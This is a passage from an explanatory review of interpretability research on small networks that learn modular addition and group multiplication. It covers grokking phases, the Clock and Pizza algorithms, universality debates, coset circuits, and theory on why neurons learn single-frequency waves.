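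The four other seeds gave similar results with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss above chance level, and removing everything else lowered it. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay used some version of this algorithm if it generalised. Later comparisons of many networks complicate that conclusion.

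### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, when test accuracy did not yet show it. They defined two measures that compute the loss after altering the logits.

Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies are kept. It is low if the algorithm works well enough to answer without help from the rest of the network. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a network that has memorized its training pairs, because there is no reason for memorized answers to concentrate at those frequencies. The more the network relies on the algorithm even for pairs it has memorized, the higher the excluded loss.

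These measures, together with the test loss, divide the training of the main network into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

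During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from memorized answers to the algorithm. Training accuracy doesn't reveal this shift because both methods get the training pairs right. On unseen pairs, the memorized part adds large errors to the logits, which outweigh the algorithm's contribution. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy during this period was higher than the whole network's. Weight decay then removes most of the memorized part during cleanup, and test performance jumps suddenly at the end of some 8,000 epochs of gradual change.

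With all five seeds, the network finished memorizing at around 1,400 epochs but reached the later phases at different times. The timing also depends on the training setup. *ExPLAIND* (2025) revisits the three phases on the same task with a transformer that had nearly memorized its training pairs by step 800 and reached 100 percent test accuracy at step 1,939.

### Why the phases happen

Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay. A network can always lower its loss a little by making its logits larger, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The algorithm can reach a given training loss with smaller weights than memorization can, so weight decay favours it. In line with this, the sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell sharply during cleanup. When they trained without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the algorithm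 didn't form. They report that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, although the epoch counts in one passage of their appendix show the opposite, which looks like an error. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms.

The size of the table also affects whether and when networks generalise, because larger tables are harder to memorize. With a modulus of 53, and so fewer than 850 training pairs, networks never generalised under the original weight decay but did so when Nanda and colleagues made it five times as strong. With a modulus of 401 and about 48,000 training pairs, networks generalised right away, without grokking.

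Like weight decay, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to grokking at two of the three strengths tested. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. The researchers speculate that the algorithm needs to be spread across many neurons, which dropout and weight decay encourage, while the absolute penalty pushes a network to use only a few.

A researcher has to know the key frequencies to compute the two measures, and Nanda and colleagues took those frequencies from the fully trained network. They acknowledge that they can't predict when a network will grok.

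If a measure changes before test accuracy does, that is only weak evidence that it has detected the algorithm. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 two-layer transformers on multiplication and other group tables and tracked how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency (or its equivalent for the group). In all 179 runs that grokked, memorization also came before grokking, on average by a wider margin than the shared frequency did. The timing of the shared frequency was only weakly related to the timing of grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that a shared frequency causes grokking on modular addition.

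Restricted and excluded loss are less open to this objection because they measure how much the outputs depend on the key frequencies. But to show that the delay comes from forming the structure, researchers have to intervene in training. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* argues that pushing a network towards the right internal structure should shorten the delay, while an equally strong push towards a wrong structure should not. The paper reports that the effect depended on whether the features of the generalising solution could satisfy the imposed structure, not on the strength of the push.

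### An earlier trace of the algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the key frequencies play no part during memorization. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Anand Swaroop found traces of the algorithm in a different kind of network by the end of memorization.

Swaroop's networks have no attention, and their input weights come close to square waves. Each has one layer of 256 ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero. The networks learned addition modulo 97 from 30 percent of the table, with weight decay and 15 seeds. But ReLU neurons don't always learn square waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network mainly on the full table modulo 23 and found weights that match cosines almost perfectly.

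The phase of the waves, meaning where they peak, matters more than their shape. Each neuron has one wave of weights over a, one over b and one over the answers. In nearly all the neurons with clear waves, the three have the same frequency, and the phase of the answer wave is the sum of the other two phases. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20 boosts the answer 30 most. Each neuron indicates the answer only roughly, but the errors largely cancel over many neurons with different frequencies and phases. Swaroop showed this by building networks without any training, using random input phases and setting each output phase to their sum. With 256 neurons and square input waves, these networks got 98.5 percent of pairs right.

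Swaroop also trained networks on data in which up to 30 percent of the labels were wrong. At 30 percent, the networks memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones and never generalized. They scored 0.40 percent on the unseen pairs, below the 1 percent expected from random guessing.

To test whether these networks still contained the algorithm, Swaroop rebuilt them using only each neuron's strongest frequency and its three phases. The procedure replaces the learned weights with perfect square waves for the inputs and a perfect cosine for the outputs, all of the same height. This keeps four numbers per neuron, about 1,000 in all, from a network with some 74,500 weights. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8 percent accuracy. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1 percent, so the procedure can't produce the answers by itself.

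The 95.8 percent comes from networks at the end of long training runs that never grokked, so it doesn't show what a network contains before grokking. For that, Swaroop rebuilt networks from copies saved when training accuracy first reached 99 percent:

| Wrong labels | Network when it has memorized | Rebuilt from that copy | Network at the end of training | Rebuilt from that copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
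| 0% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 0.02% | 82.9% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 67.6% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

In the first row, a network trained on clean labels has just memorized its training pairs and gets essentially no unseen pairs right, but the frequencies and phases in its weights are already good enough for 85 percent accuracy. Swaroop concludes that grokking "does not discover the correct algorithm" but sharpens one already there.

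This overstates the result somewhat. In the three clean runs that Swaroop examined most closely, no neuron had a clear wave at this stage, and only 16 percent of neurons had the same strongest frequency in all three sets of weights. The rebuilding supplies much of what is missing, including pure waves, a shared frequency within each neuron and equal heights. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases instead, accuracy fell from 85 to 55 percent. Someone who already knows the algorithm can reconstruct it from the faint pattern in the weights at this stage, but the network can't yet use that pattern to add.

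The procedure can also miss an algorithm that is there. Networks with a different type of neuron, tanh, learned to add with 99.6 percent accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored about 1 percent. The original networks' output phases are often half a turn away from the sum of the input phases, which the procedure doesn't allow for.

Swaroop's result is compatible with the three phases because the two studies measured different things. Restricted loss shows whether the key frequencies are strong enough to produce right answers, and a faint pattern could exist in the weights long before they are. Swaroop tested only networks without attention, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer may have had a similar pattern at epoch 1,400. If it did, circuit formation started during memorization, and training strengthened an existing pattern over the next 8,000 epochs.

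## Comparing many networks trained on the same table

Two networks that add perfectly modulo 59 give the same answer in all 3,481 cells of the table, so researchers have to compare their internal computations to find out whether they add in the same way.

Universality is the general hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that if it holds, insights from small networks will carry over to large ones. Otherwise, researchers would do better to develop automated methods that work on large networks directly.

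A full table lets researchers compare networks with the same behaviour. They can vary the seed, architecture or training settings and keep only the networks that get every tested cell right, so any remaining difference lies in how the networks compute. They can also change the operation to a related one and see whether the same explanation still fits.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name Clock to the angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and described a second method, the Pizza. They trained one-layer transformers on 80 percent of the table for addition modulo 59 and kept the runs that got all the other pairs right.

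The Clock needs products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, which attention can compute. In some networks, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that every head weighted both operands equally for every input. This fixed attention can only add the two embeddings.

Adding two points on a circle gives twice their midpoint, and the Pizza algorithm uses this midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the lines cut the face into slices like a pizza.

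The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At frequency 1 modulo 59, the midpoint of two numbers 29 apart is 0.027 from the centre of a circle with radius 1.

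The weakness shows up in the formulas for the logit of a candidate answer c, where w is 2πk/59 for frequency k:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between a and b. When a and b are nearly opposite each other at one frequency, this factor shrinks all the logits at that frequency. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently around the circle, so a network can use them to compensate for the pairs that give small logits at the first.

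The neurons can carry out the Pizza algorithm without multiplying. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is close to a wave in a + b times the extra factor. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to 0.85 cos 2t, which accounts for 99 percent of its variance. The outputs of two ReLU neurons, one applied to x and one to −x, add up to |x|.

### Measurements that separate them

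Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort networks automatically. One of them, distance irrelevance, takes the logit of the right answer on every pair and divides the average spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference a − b by their spread over the whole table. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on the difference, as the Pizza algorithm predicts.

Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of slightly changing the embedding of a with that of slightly changing the embedding of b. A small change to either number has the same effect on a sum x + y, but in a product xy, the effect of changing x depends on y. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so it scores close to 100 percent, while the Clock scores lower.

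They also removed everything from the embeddings except the three strongest circles. For one example of each kind, they found:

| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 percent of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits for each circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. Someone who knew only the Clock could have mistaken this network for a noisy Clock, and Nanda and colleagues counted a network for which the figure was 64 percent as a variation on their algorithm.

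Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see what determines which method a network learns. Networks with circular embeddings mostly switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at higher shares. But architecture doesn't completely determine the method. After several tries with a network eight times the usual width, they found one with fully ordinary attention that met their criteria for a Pizza.

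These results exclude most of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that passed the test for circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use the same algorithm if it is described abstractly enough. They base this description on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory. For example, the theorem implies that a number from 0 to 65 is determined by its remainders on division by 6 and by 11. Only 21 leaves remainders of 3 and 10, respectively. To add modulo 66, one can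 therefore add the remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 separately, then find the number from 0 to 65 that fits both results.

A neuron can pick out such a remainder. At frequency 11 modulo 66, a wave has the same height for all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6, a set called a coset. A prime modulus like 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets. At frequency 14 modulo 59, adding 38 to a number moves the wave by only 1/59 of a turn. If the wave peaks at 0, its next highest values are at 38 and 21, followed by 17 and 42. Numbers that are close in this order form an approximate coset.

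A neuron that sends this wave to the logits raises 29 of the 59 answers and lowers the other 30. Neurons at other frequencies raise different sets, and the right answer is the one they all raise. By an approximate calculation with randomly chosen frequencies, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues tested this account by training 500 networks on addition modulo 59 for each combination of architecture (ordinary attention, fixed attention or no attention) and width. Most first-layer neurons, before the ReLU, were close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency, and the fit improved as the networks got wider. They also trained ten networks with different seeds at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. All ten networks kept perfect accuracy over much of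 this range. Deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer.

Networks were initially expected to use the exact theorem when the modulus allows it. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, frequencies that give exact cosets came up more often than others, but networks often learned just one of them, along with several that give only approximate cosets.

The number of frequencies also depended on the architecture. One-layer networks without attention or learned embeddings used every available frequency. Adding learned embeddings or a second layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

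Their experiments are good evidence that first-layer neurons each follow a single wave across many settings. The claim of one universal algorithm adds less than it seems to, because any neuron that follows a wave is by definition active on an approximate coset, as they acknowledge in their proof. The Clock and the Pizza both combine waves of several frequencies, so both fit the description of this algorithm. Two networks can therefore share it and still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described.

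McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the looping embeddings. Two embedding directions plotted against each other form a circle if they come from the same frequency and a looping curve if they don't. This can't explain every network that failed the test for circles, because the test checks each direction separately, so two pure waves of different frequencies would pass.

### Discs and doughnuts

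Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenge the Clock and Pizza distinction more directly by comparing the shapes that groups of neurons form. They take all first-layer neurons with the same frequency and record each neuron's total input before the ReLU. Each pair (a, b) becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron, so the full table gives 3,481 points.

If every neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, the cloud's shape depends on the waves' phases, which determine where they peak. If the two waves in each neuron have the same phase, every neuron's total depends only on the two coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the cloud is a flat disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons preserve the positions of a and b separately, and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circular direction for each operand.

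Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. For one frequency in each network, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the cloud of points formed a disc in both the Clock and the Pizza.

They then trained transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two kinds of network without attention. One of these adds the embeddings of a and b, and the other places them side by side. The main text gives a total of 703 networks, but the appendix gives 703 of each kind. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked at or near a = b when the numbers were arranged in the order of the neuron's wave. On a statistical measure of distance, the two transformers' distributions of peaks were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from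 those of the networks with side-by-side embeddings, which formed a torus.

Counting the holes in the clouds gave a similar result for networks with one to three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. A disc has no holes, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a cavity. Both transformers usually had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. The networks with side-by-side embeddings went from a torus to a circle.

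Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", which goes further than their evidence. Their theorem rules out the Clock by assuming that neurons only add a wave in a to a wave in b. But they report that some neurons in ordinary-attention transformers also contain a wave in a + b, and Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads whose outputs contained products.

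They also recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, where Zhong and colleagues had used a random 100. The two types of transformer were 0.78 apart on this measure, which they label a very strong difference in their table, compared with 0.21 on distance irrelevance, though individual networks of the two types sometimes overlapped. They nevertheless describe the two types as "very close to each other under all metrics". They also trained with small batches and different weight decay, so their networks are not an exact replication of the earlier ones.

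The evidence fits a gradual difference between the two kinds of transformer better than it fits two separate algorithms. Both rely heavily on the midpoint. Ordinary attention also adds some multiplication, and the amount varies with training.

### From addition to groups

Researchers can also test whether an explanation still holds when the operation changes. Modular addition forms a group, and so do the permutations (rearrangements) of a row of objects. Every group has an identity, a member that changes nothing, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. Unlike in addition, order can matter when combining permutations. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

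Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each member of the group so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. For permutations of five objects, the sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, the standard representation, describes how a permutation rearranges five coordinates. It needs only 4 × 4 matrices because rearranging the coordinates doesn't change their average.

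The algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them, which gives the matrix for ab. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies by the matrix of c's inverse and sums the diagonal entries. The sum is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

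Chughtai and colleagues first studied a network with 128 neurons and no attention, trained on permutations of five objects. The sign and standard representations together explained 85 percent of the variance in its logits. Seven neurons used the sign representation, 119 used the standard one, and 2 were always off. When the researchers removed the standard representation of the product ab from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.8 of a network that gives all 120 answers equal probability.

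They then trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, using four seeds for each combination. All 56 networks appeared to use the algorithm, but the representations they used varied. Of another 50 networks trained on permutations of five objects, most used two representations and some used more. These networks consistently learned the sign representation first. None of them learned the largest representation, which uses 6 × 6 matrices, but they often learned one with 5 × 5 matrices rather than a simpler one.

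Chughtai and colleagues split universality into a weak and a strong claim. They found support for the weak claim, that all networks draw on one family of circuits, but rejected the strong claim, that networks trained in similar ways learn the same circuits. A researcher can therefore identify the family by studying one network, but can't predict which of its circuits another network will use.

### Matrices or cosets

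The support for weak universality depends on whether the networks multiply matrices. Across the seven groups, terms for the product ab accounted for only 8 to 17 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity. Terms for a or b alone accounted for most of the rest.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, interpreted networks trained on permutations of five and six objects differently, describing a circuit based on cosets. They tested this account with ablations and by swapping activity between inputs. Cosets come from a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. With five objects, the 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup. One of its cosets contains the 24 permutations that move the fifth object to place 2. The subgroup has one coset for each place, and the five together cover all 120 permutations.

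A network could use such cosets in a simple circuit. Suppose it has to compute whether doing b and then a moves the fifth object to place 2. The answer depends only on where b puts that object and which place a moves to place 2. The weights can give each of the five places a different number, and a neuron can subtract the number for one of these two places from the number for the other. A second neuron does the subtraction in reverse. Both neurons stay off exactly when the two places match, much as the hidden neurons in the 1986 symmetry network did when the two halves of a string matched. Similar pairs of neurons can check the other objects and places.

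This circuit computes some of the same quantities as the matrix algorithm. If each permutation is written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, one entry of the matrix for ab is 1 when the fifth object ends up in place 2 and 0 when it doesn't. Apart from a constant, that entry belongs to the standard representation. Both readings are therefore consistent with strong traces of that representation in the embeddings, neurons and logits, and with the fact that Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices for ab from the neurons' activity.

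The two readings differ on the step in between. On the matrix reading, the neurons multiply entries of the matrix for a by entries of the matrix for b, and the network adds up the products. On the coset reading, the neurons detect whether ab belongs to a particular coset, without multiplying matrices. The input weights can help distinguish the two. If a neuron's input weights for b depend only on where b puts the fifth object, they take at most five different values across the 120 permutations, whereas the standard representation alone allows up to 120. A stricter test is to compare how much accuracy can be proved using each reading.

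McCracken and colleagues take the coset result to show that the matrix algorithm is not universal. They also use it to support their conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their own experiments cover only addition, and they acknowledge that the groups between modular addition and the full set of permutations remain untested.

### What a population of networks adds

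One network can show that a method is possible, but estimating how common the method is takes many. The more networks there are, the rarer the exceptions they can reveal. If networks trained from four seeds all use the same method, exceptions could still make up about half of all runs at the 95 percent confidence level. With 50 seeds, the limit falls to about 6 percent, and with 703 to about 0.4 percent. The 6 × 6 representation missing from the networks of Chughtai and colleagues could therefore still appear in one run out of 20.

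Training many networks can also reveal what a method depends on. Zhong and colleagues could link the Pizza to weak attention only because they had trained networks across the whole range of attention strengths. But training more networks doesn't settle which measurements matter, since two networks that differ in gradient symmetricity can still have similarly shaped first-layer activity.

Agreement across seeds is also weak evidence about other tasks, because changing the seed changes only the random parts of training. Every run still uses the same table, and any solution that suits it will tend to appear in all of them. Waves suit the circular structure of modular addition, so their appearance in hundreds of networks may reflect the task more than a general tendency of neural networks. More seeds on the same table couldn't separate these explanations, which would require training networks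 on tasks without that structure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison covers only modular addition.

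## What theory predicts a network will learn from the full table

Researchers found waves in almost every network they compared on modular addition. Theorists have tried to derive these waves from the table and to predict which frequency each neuron will learn. Most of their theorems concern a two-layer network without attention, whose neurons square their summed inputs. This network is simpler than the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

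### Why a full table is easier to analyse

Suppose we add 1 to every first operand and every answer in the table, wrapping round at p. Every equation is still correct, so the full table has the same entries as before. The same is true if we shift the second operand instead of the first. Because of this symmetry, no number has a special place in the data, and many terms cancel in calculations about training.

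The simplest case is a cosine summed over all the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Modulo 5, the values are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which sum to zero. They are the horizontal positions of five points spaced evenly around a circle. Turning the circle by one step moves each point to its neighbour's place, so the average position of the points doesn't change. Only the centre stays in place during a turn, so the average must be at the centre and the cosines must sum to zero. The sum is also zero for any starting phase and any frequency that isn't a multiple of p.

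Training adjusts each weight according to an average over the training cells. If the weights are mixtures of waves, this average contains products of waves. The product of two waves with frequencies j and k is a sum of waves with frequencies j + k and j − k. Both average to zero over the full table unless j and k are equal, so no terms that mix different frequencies remain.

The same cancellation happens across frequencies. Modulo 113, the sum of cos(2πks/113) over all 56 frequencies is 56 if s is zero and exactly −0.5 for any other s. A network that weighted all the frequencies equally when scoring answers would therefore give every wrong answer the same low score. With only a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, some wrong answers score much closer to the right one.

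### Weights worked out by hand

Gromov used this sum to write down weights that add modulo p. A neuron with frequency k has three waves of weights, where w stands for 2πk/p:

- for the first operand: cos(wa + φ₁)
- for the second operand: cos(wb + φ₂)
- for the candidate answer: cos(wc + φ₃)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ is their sum. Squaring the neuron's total and multiplying by the output weight gives nine waves. The useful one is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), because its phase, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, is zero. The other eight have random phases. Across N neurons, the sum of the useful waves grows in proportion to N, while the sum of the others typically grows in proportion to √N. Making the network 100 times wider therefore multiplies the useful part by 100 and the rest by only about 10.

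This argument shows only that such weights exist, so Gromov tested whether training finds them. He trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, some with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, others with AdamW, a common training method that he found speeds up grokking. In both cases φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the handmade weights to reach perfect accuracy, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. Their weights were also noisier, with some strength outside the main frequency.

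The recipe covers any rule of the form f(a) + g(b). For a² + b², a² and b² replace a and b inside the cosines, and the handmade network gets every pair right. For (a + b)², it gets only about 51 percent of pairs right, because most squares have two square roots modulo a prime and the output weights can encode only one of them.

### Waves as the solution with the widest margin

Other weights also fit the whole table, including some with no clear frequencies. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, argued that training tends to produce waves because they give the widest margin. The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the cell where that lead is smallest. Larger weights make any lead larger, so the comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed.

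If a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 when p = 113) and the largest possible margin, then provably each neuron uses a single frequency, with phases that follow Gromov's rule, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

The smallest lead is hard to work with because it depends on whichever cell is worst. Morwani and colleagues instead average the lead over the whole table, weighting every cell equally, as the table's symmetry suggests. They then show that the network that maximizes this average has the same lead on every cell, so its average and smallest leads are equal. Each neuron's contribution to the average is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the strengths of the neuron's three waves at that frequency. Because the strengths are multiplied, a neuron contributes most when it puts all its weight on one frequency. If it splits its squared weights equally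 between two, its contribution falls to at most 71 percent of what one frequency would give.

The theorem assumes the full table, neurons that square their totals, and no biases (constants added to a neuron's total). It measures the size of the weights by summing the cubes of the neurons' sizes. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so the usual sum of squares would favour a few very large neurons. The link to training holds for networks with the lowest possible loss under a vanishingly small penalty on the weights, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds them.

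In experiments that matched these conditions, the trained networks came close to the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. In networks trained modulo 71 with ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90 percent of a typical neuron's squared strength, so the prediction was roughly right even under conditions the proof does not cover.

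The prediction that every frequency appears is less general. It agrees with McCracken and colleagues' finding for one-layer networks without attention or learned embeddings, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only 5 of its 56 frequencies. For permutations of five objects, Morwani and colleagues proved that a widest-margin network uses all six representations other than the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation, and their trained network matched the theory. But most of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on the same group used only two representations. Margin maximization therefore explains why each neuron specialises in one frequency or representation better than it explains which ones a standard network learns.

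### Adding up the neurons' votes

He et al. looked more closely at how the neurons combine. Their main network had 512 ReLU neurons, used the same input weights for both operands, and trained on all 529 cells of the modulo-23 table. Every neuron learned one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, which is Gromov's rule with φ₁ equal to φ₂. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all neurons had similar strengths.

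They then swapped the ReLU for other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4 percent, which is chance level, with x and x³. This happens because ReLU equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels when the phases are evenly spread. The result partly justifies studying squared totals in place of ReLUs, at least in a trained network.

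With squared totals and evenly spread phases, the neurons of one frequency contribute

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

apart from a constant factor. The first part is the square of the extra factor in the Pizza formula. Multiplying out gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

Adding up all the frequencies turns each cosine into a spike at one answer. The tallest spike is at the correct answer, a + b, and spikes half as high appear at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the correct answer, 13, scores 10.5 up to a common scale, while 6 and 20 score 4.75 each and every other answer scores −1. He and colleagues call this majority voting, since each neuron's output is a biased signal of the answer and the biases mostly cancel. The two false spikes come from using the same weights for both operands. In Gromov's network, the corresponding waves have random phases and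 cancel too.

He and colleagues proved this formula for an idealised network with the same number of neurons at each frequency, equal strengths and exactly balanced phases. If its weights are large enough, such a network puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. In their experiments, wide networks came close to this arrangement through training.

To test whether it makes good use of the neurons, they built networks with 128 neurons of fixed strength and varied the number of frequencies:

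| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Keeping all the frequencies but restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing. However, this comparison holds the size of the weights fixed. A network that can grow its weights can do well with far fewer frequencies, as the transformer did.

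### How one frequency takes over a neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He et al. worked out how one frequency comes to dominate. If the starting weights are very small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so at first no neuron affects how another one changes. The cancellations over the full table also keep the frequencies within a neuron from affecting each other.

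Each frequency then depends on only three quantities: its strength in the input weights, α, its strength in the output weights, β, and the misalignment D, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. They change at these rates:

- α: 2pαβ cos D
- β: pα² cos D
- D: −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A frequency with a misalignment of 30 degrees grows at 87 percent of the maximum rate for its strength. At 120 degrees, it shrinks until its phases have turned far enough towards alignment, then starts to grow. Growth also speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so one that starts slightly ahead can come to dominate. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

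If all frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment provably comes to dominate with high probability. In simulations, a larger initial strength also helped a frequency dominate. The proofs assume squared totals and the full table, and they cover only the start of training, while the weights are small. The theorem on how fast the phases align also leaves out approximation errors.

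This analysis connects margin maximization to actual training. While the weights are small, lowering the loss is approximately the same as increasing the right answer's average lead over all the answers. Morwani and colleagues use a slightly different margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the worst cell, but their proof uses a very similar average as an intermediate step.

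Networks with squared totals often train badly because neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow so fast that they dominate the others. He and colleagues therefore used ReLUs in their main experiments, but they have only a partial theoretical result for them. If a ReLU neuron already has a single frequency, a training step mostly strengthens that frequency but also adds a little strength at its multiples, by an amount that falls with the square of the multiple. The proposition restricts the output weights to odd multiples, but its proof and the experiments suggest that the restriction applies to the input weights, so the proposition seems to swap the two layers. A square wave contains only odd multiples of its base frequency, so this effect may be related to Swaroop's finding of input weights that nearly form a square wave.

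### Deriving the waves from the data

He et al. break the weights into waves from the start, which assumes that waves are the right components. A later paper, *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derives the waves from statistics of the training data.

For each value of a, the paper counts how often each combination of b and answer occurs. In the full addition table modulo 5, when a = 2, the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of b give the answers 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1. The counts for a = 2 therefore describe a shift by two places, and every other value of a gives a different shift. When the weights are small, these counts determine the main part of each training step.

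Some patterns keep their form under every shift, meaning that a shift by one place only multiplies them by a fixed number. Because p shifts return a pattern to where it started, these patterns must be waves, counting each cosine and sine pair as one complex-valued wave. Rewriting the weights in terms of waves therefore splits training into separate problems, one for each frequency. The resulting equations resemble those of He and colleagues, but they have separate weights for each operand and an extra term for weight decay.

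That term accounts for the threshold effect of weight decay. Each wave grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two waves' strengths, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to its own strength. Suppose all three waves have aligned phases and the same strength s. Then s changes at a rate of Cs² − λs, where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the task and the neurons. The waves grow if s is above λ/C and fade if it is below.

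The experiments trained a network with 2,000 neurons and GELU activations (a smooth relative of ReLU) on 80 percent of the table modulo 113, with a tenth of the training labels randomised. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training data and got no test pairs right. With moderate weight decay, it generalised and did not fit the wrong labels. Doubling the weight decay stopped it from learning at all. When the network generalised, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had a clear frequency.

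A more direct test of the theory was to predict the frequency of individual neurons. The paper ran the simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights, on the full table modulo 7 with 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93 percent of those matched the prediction. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

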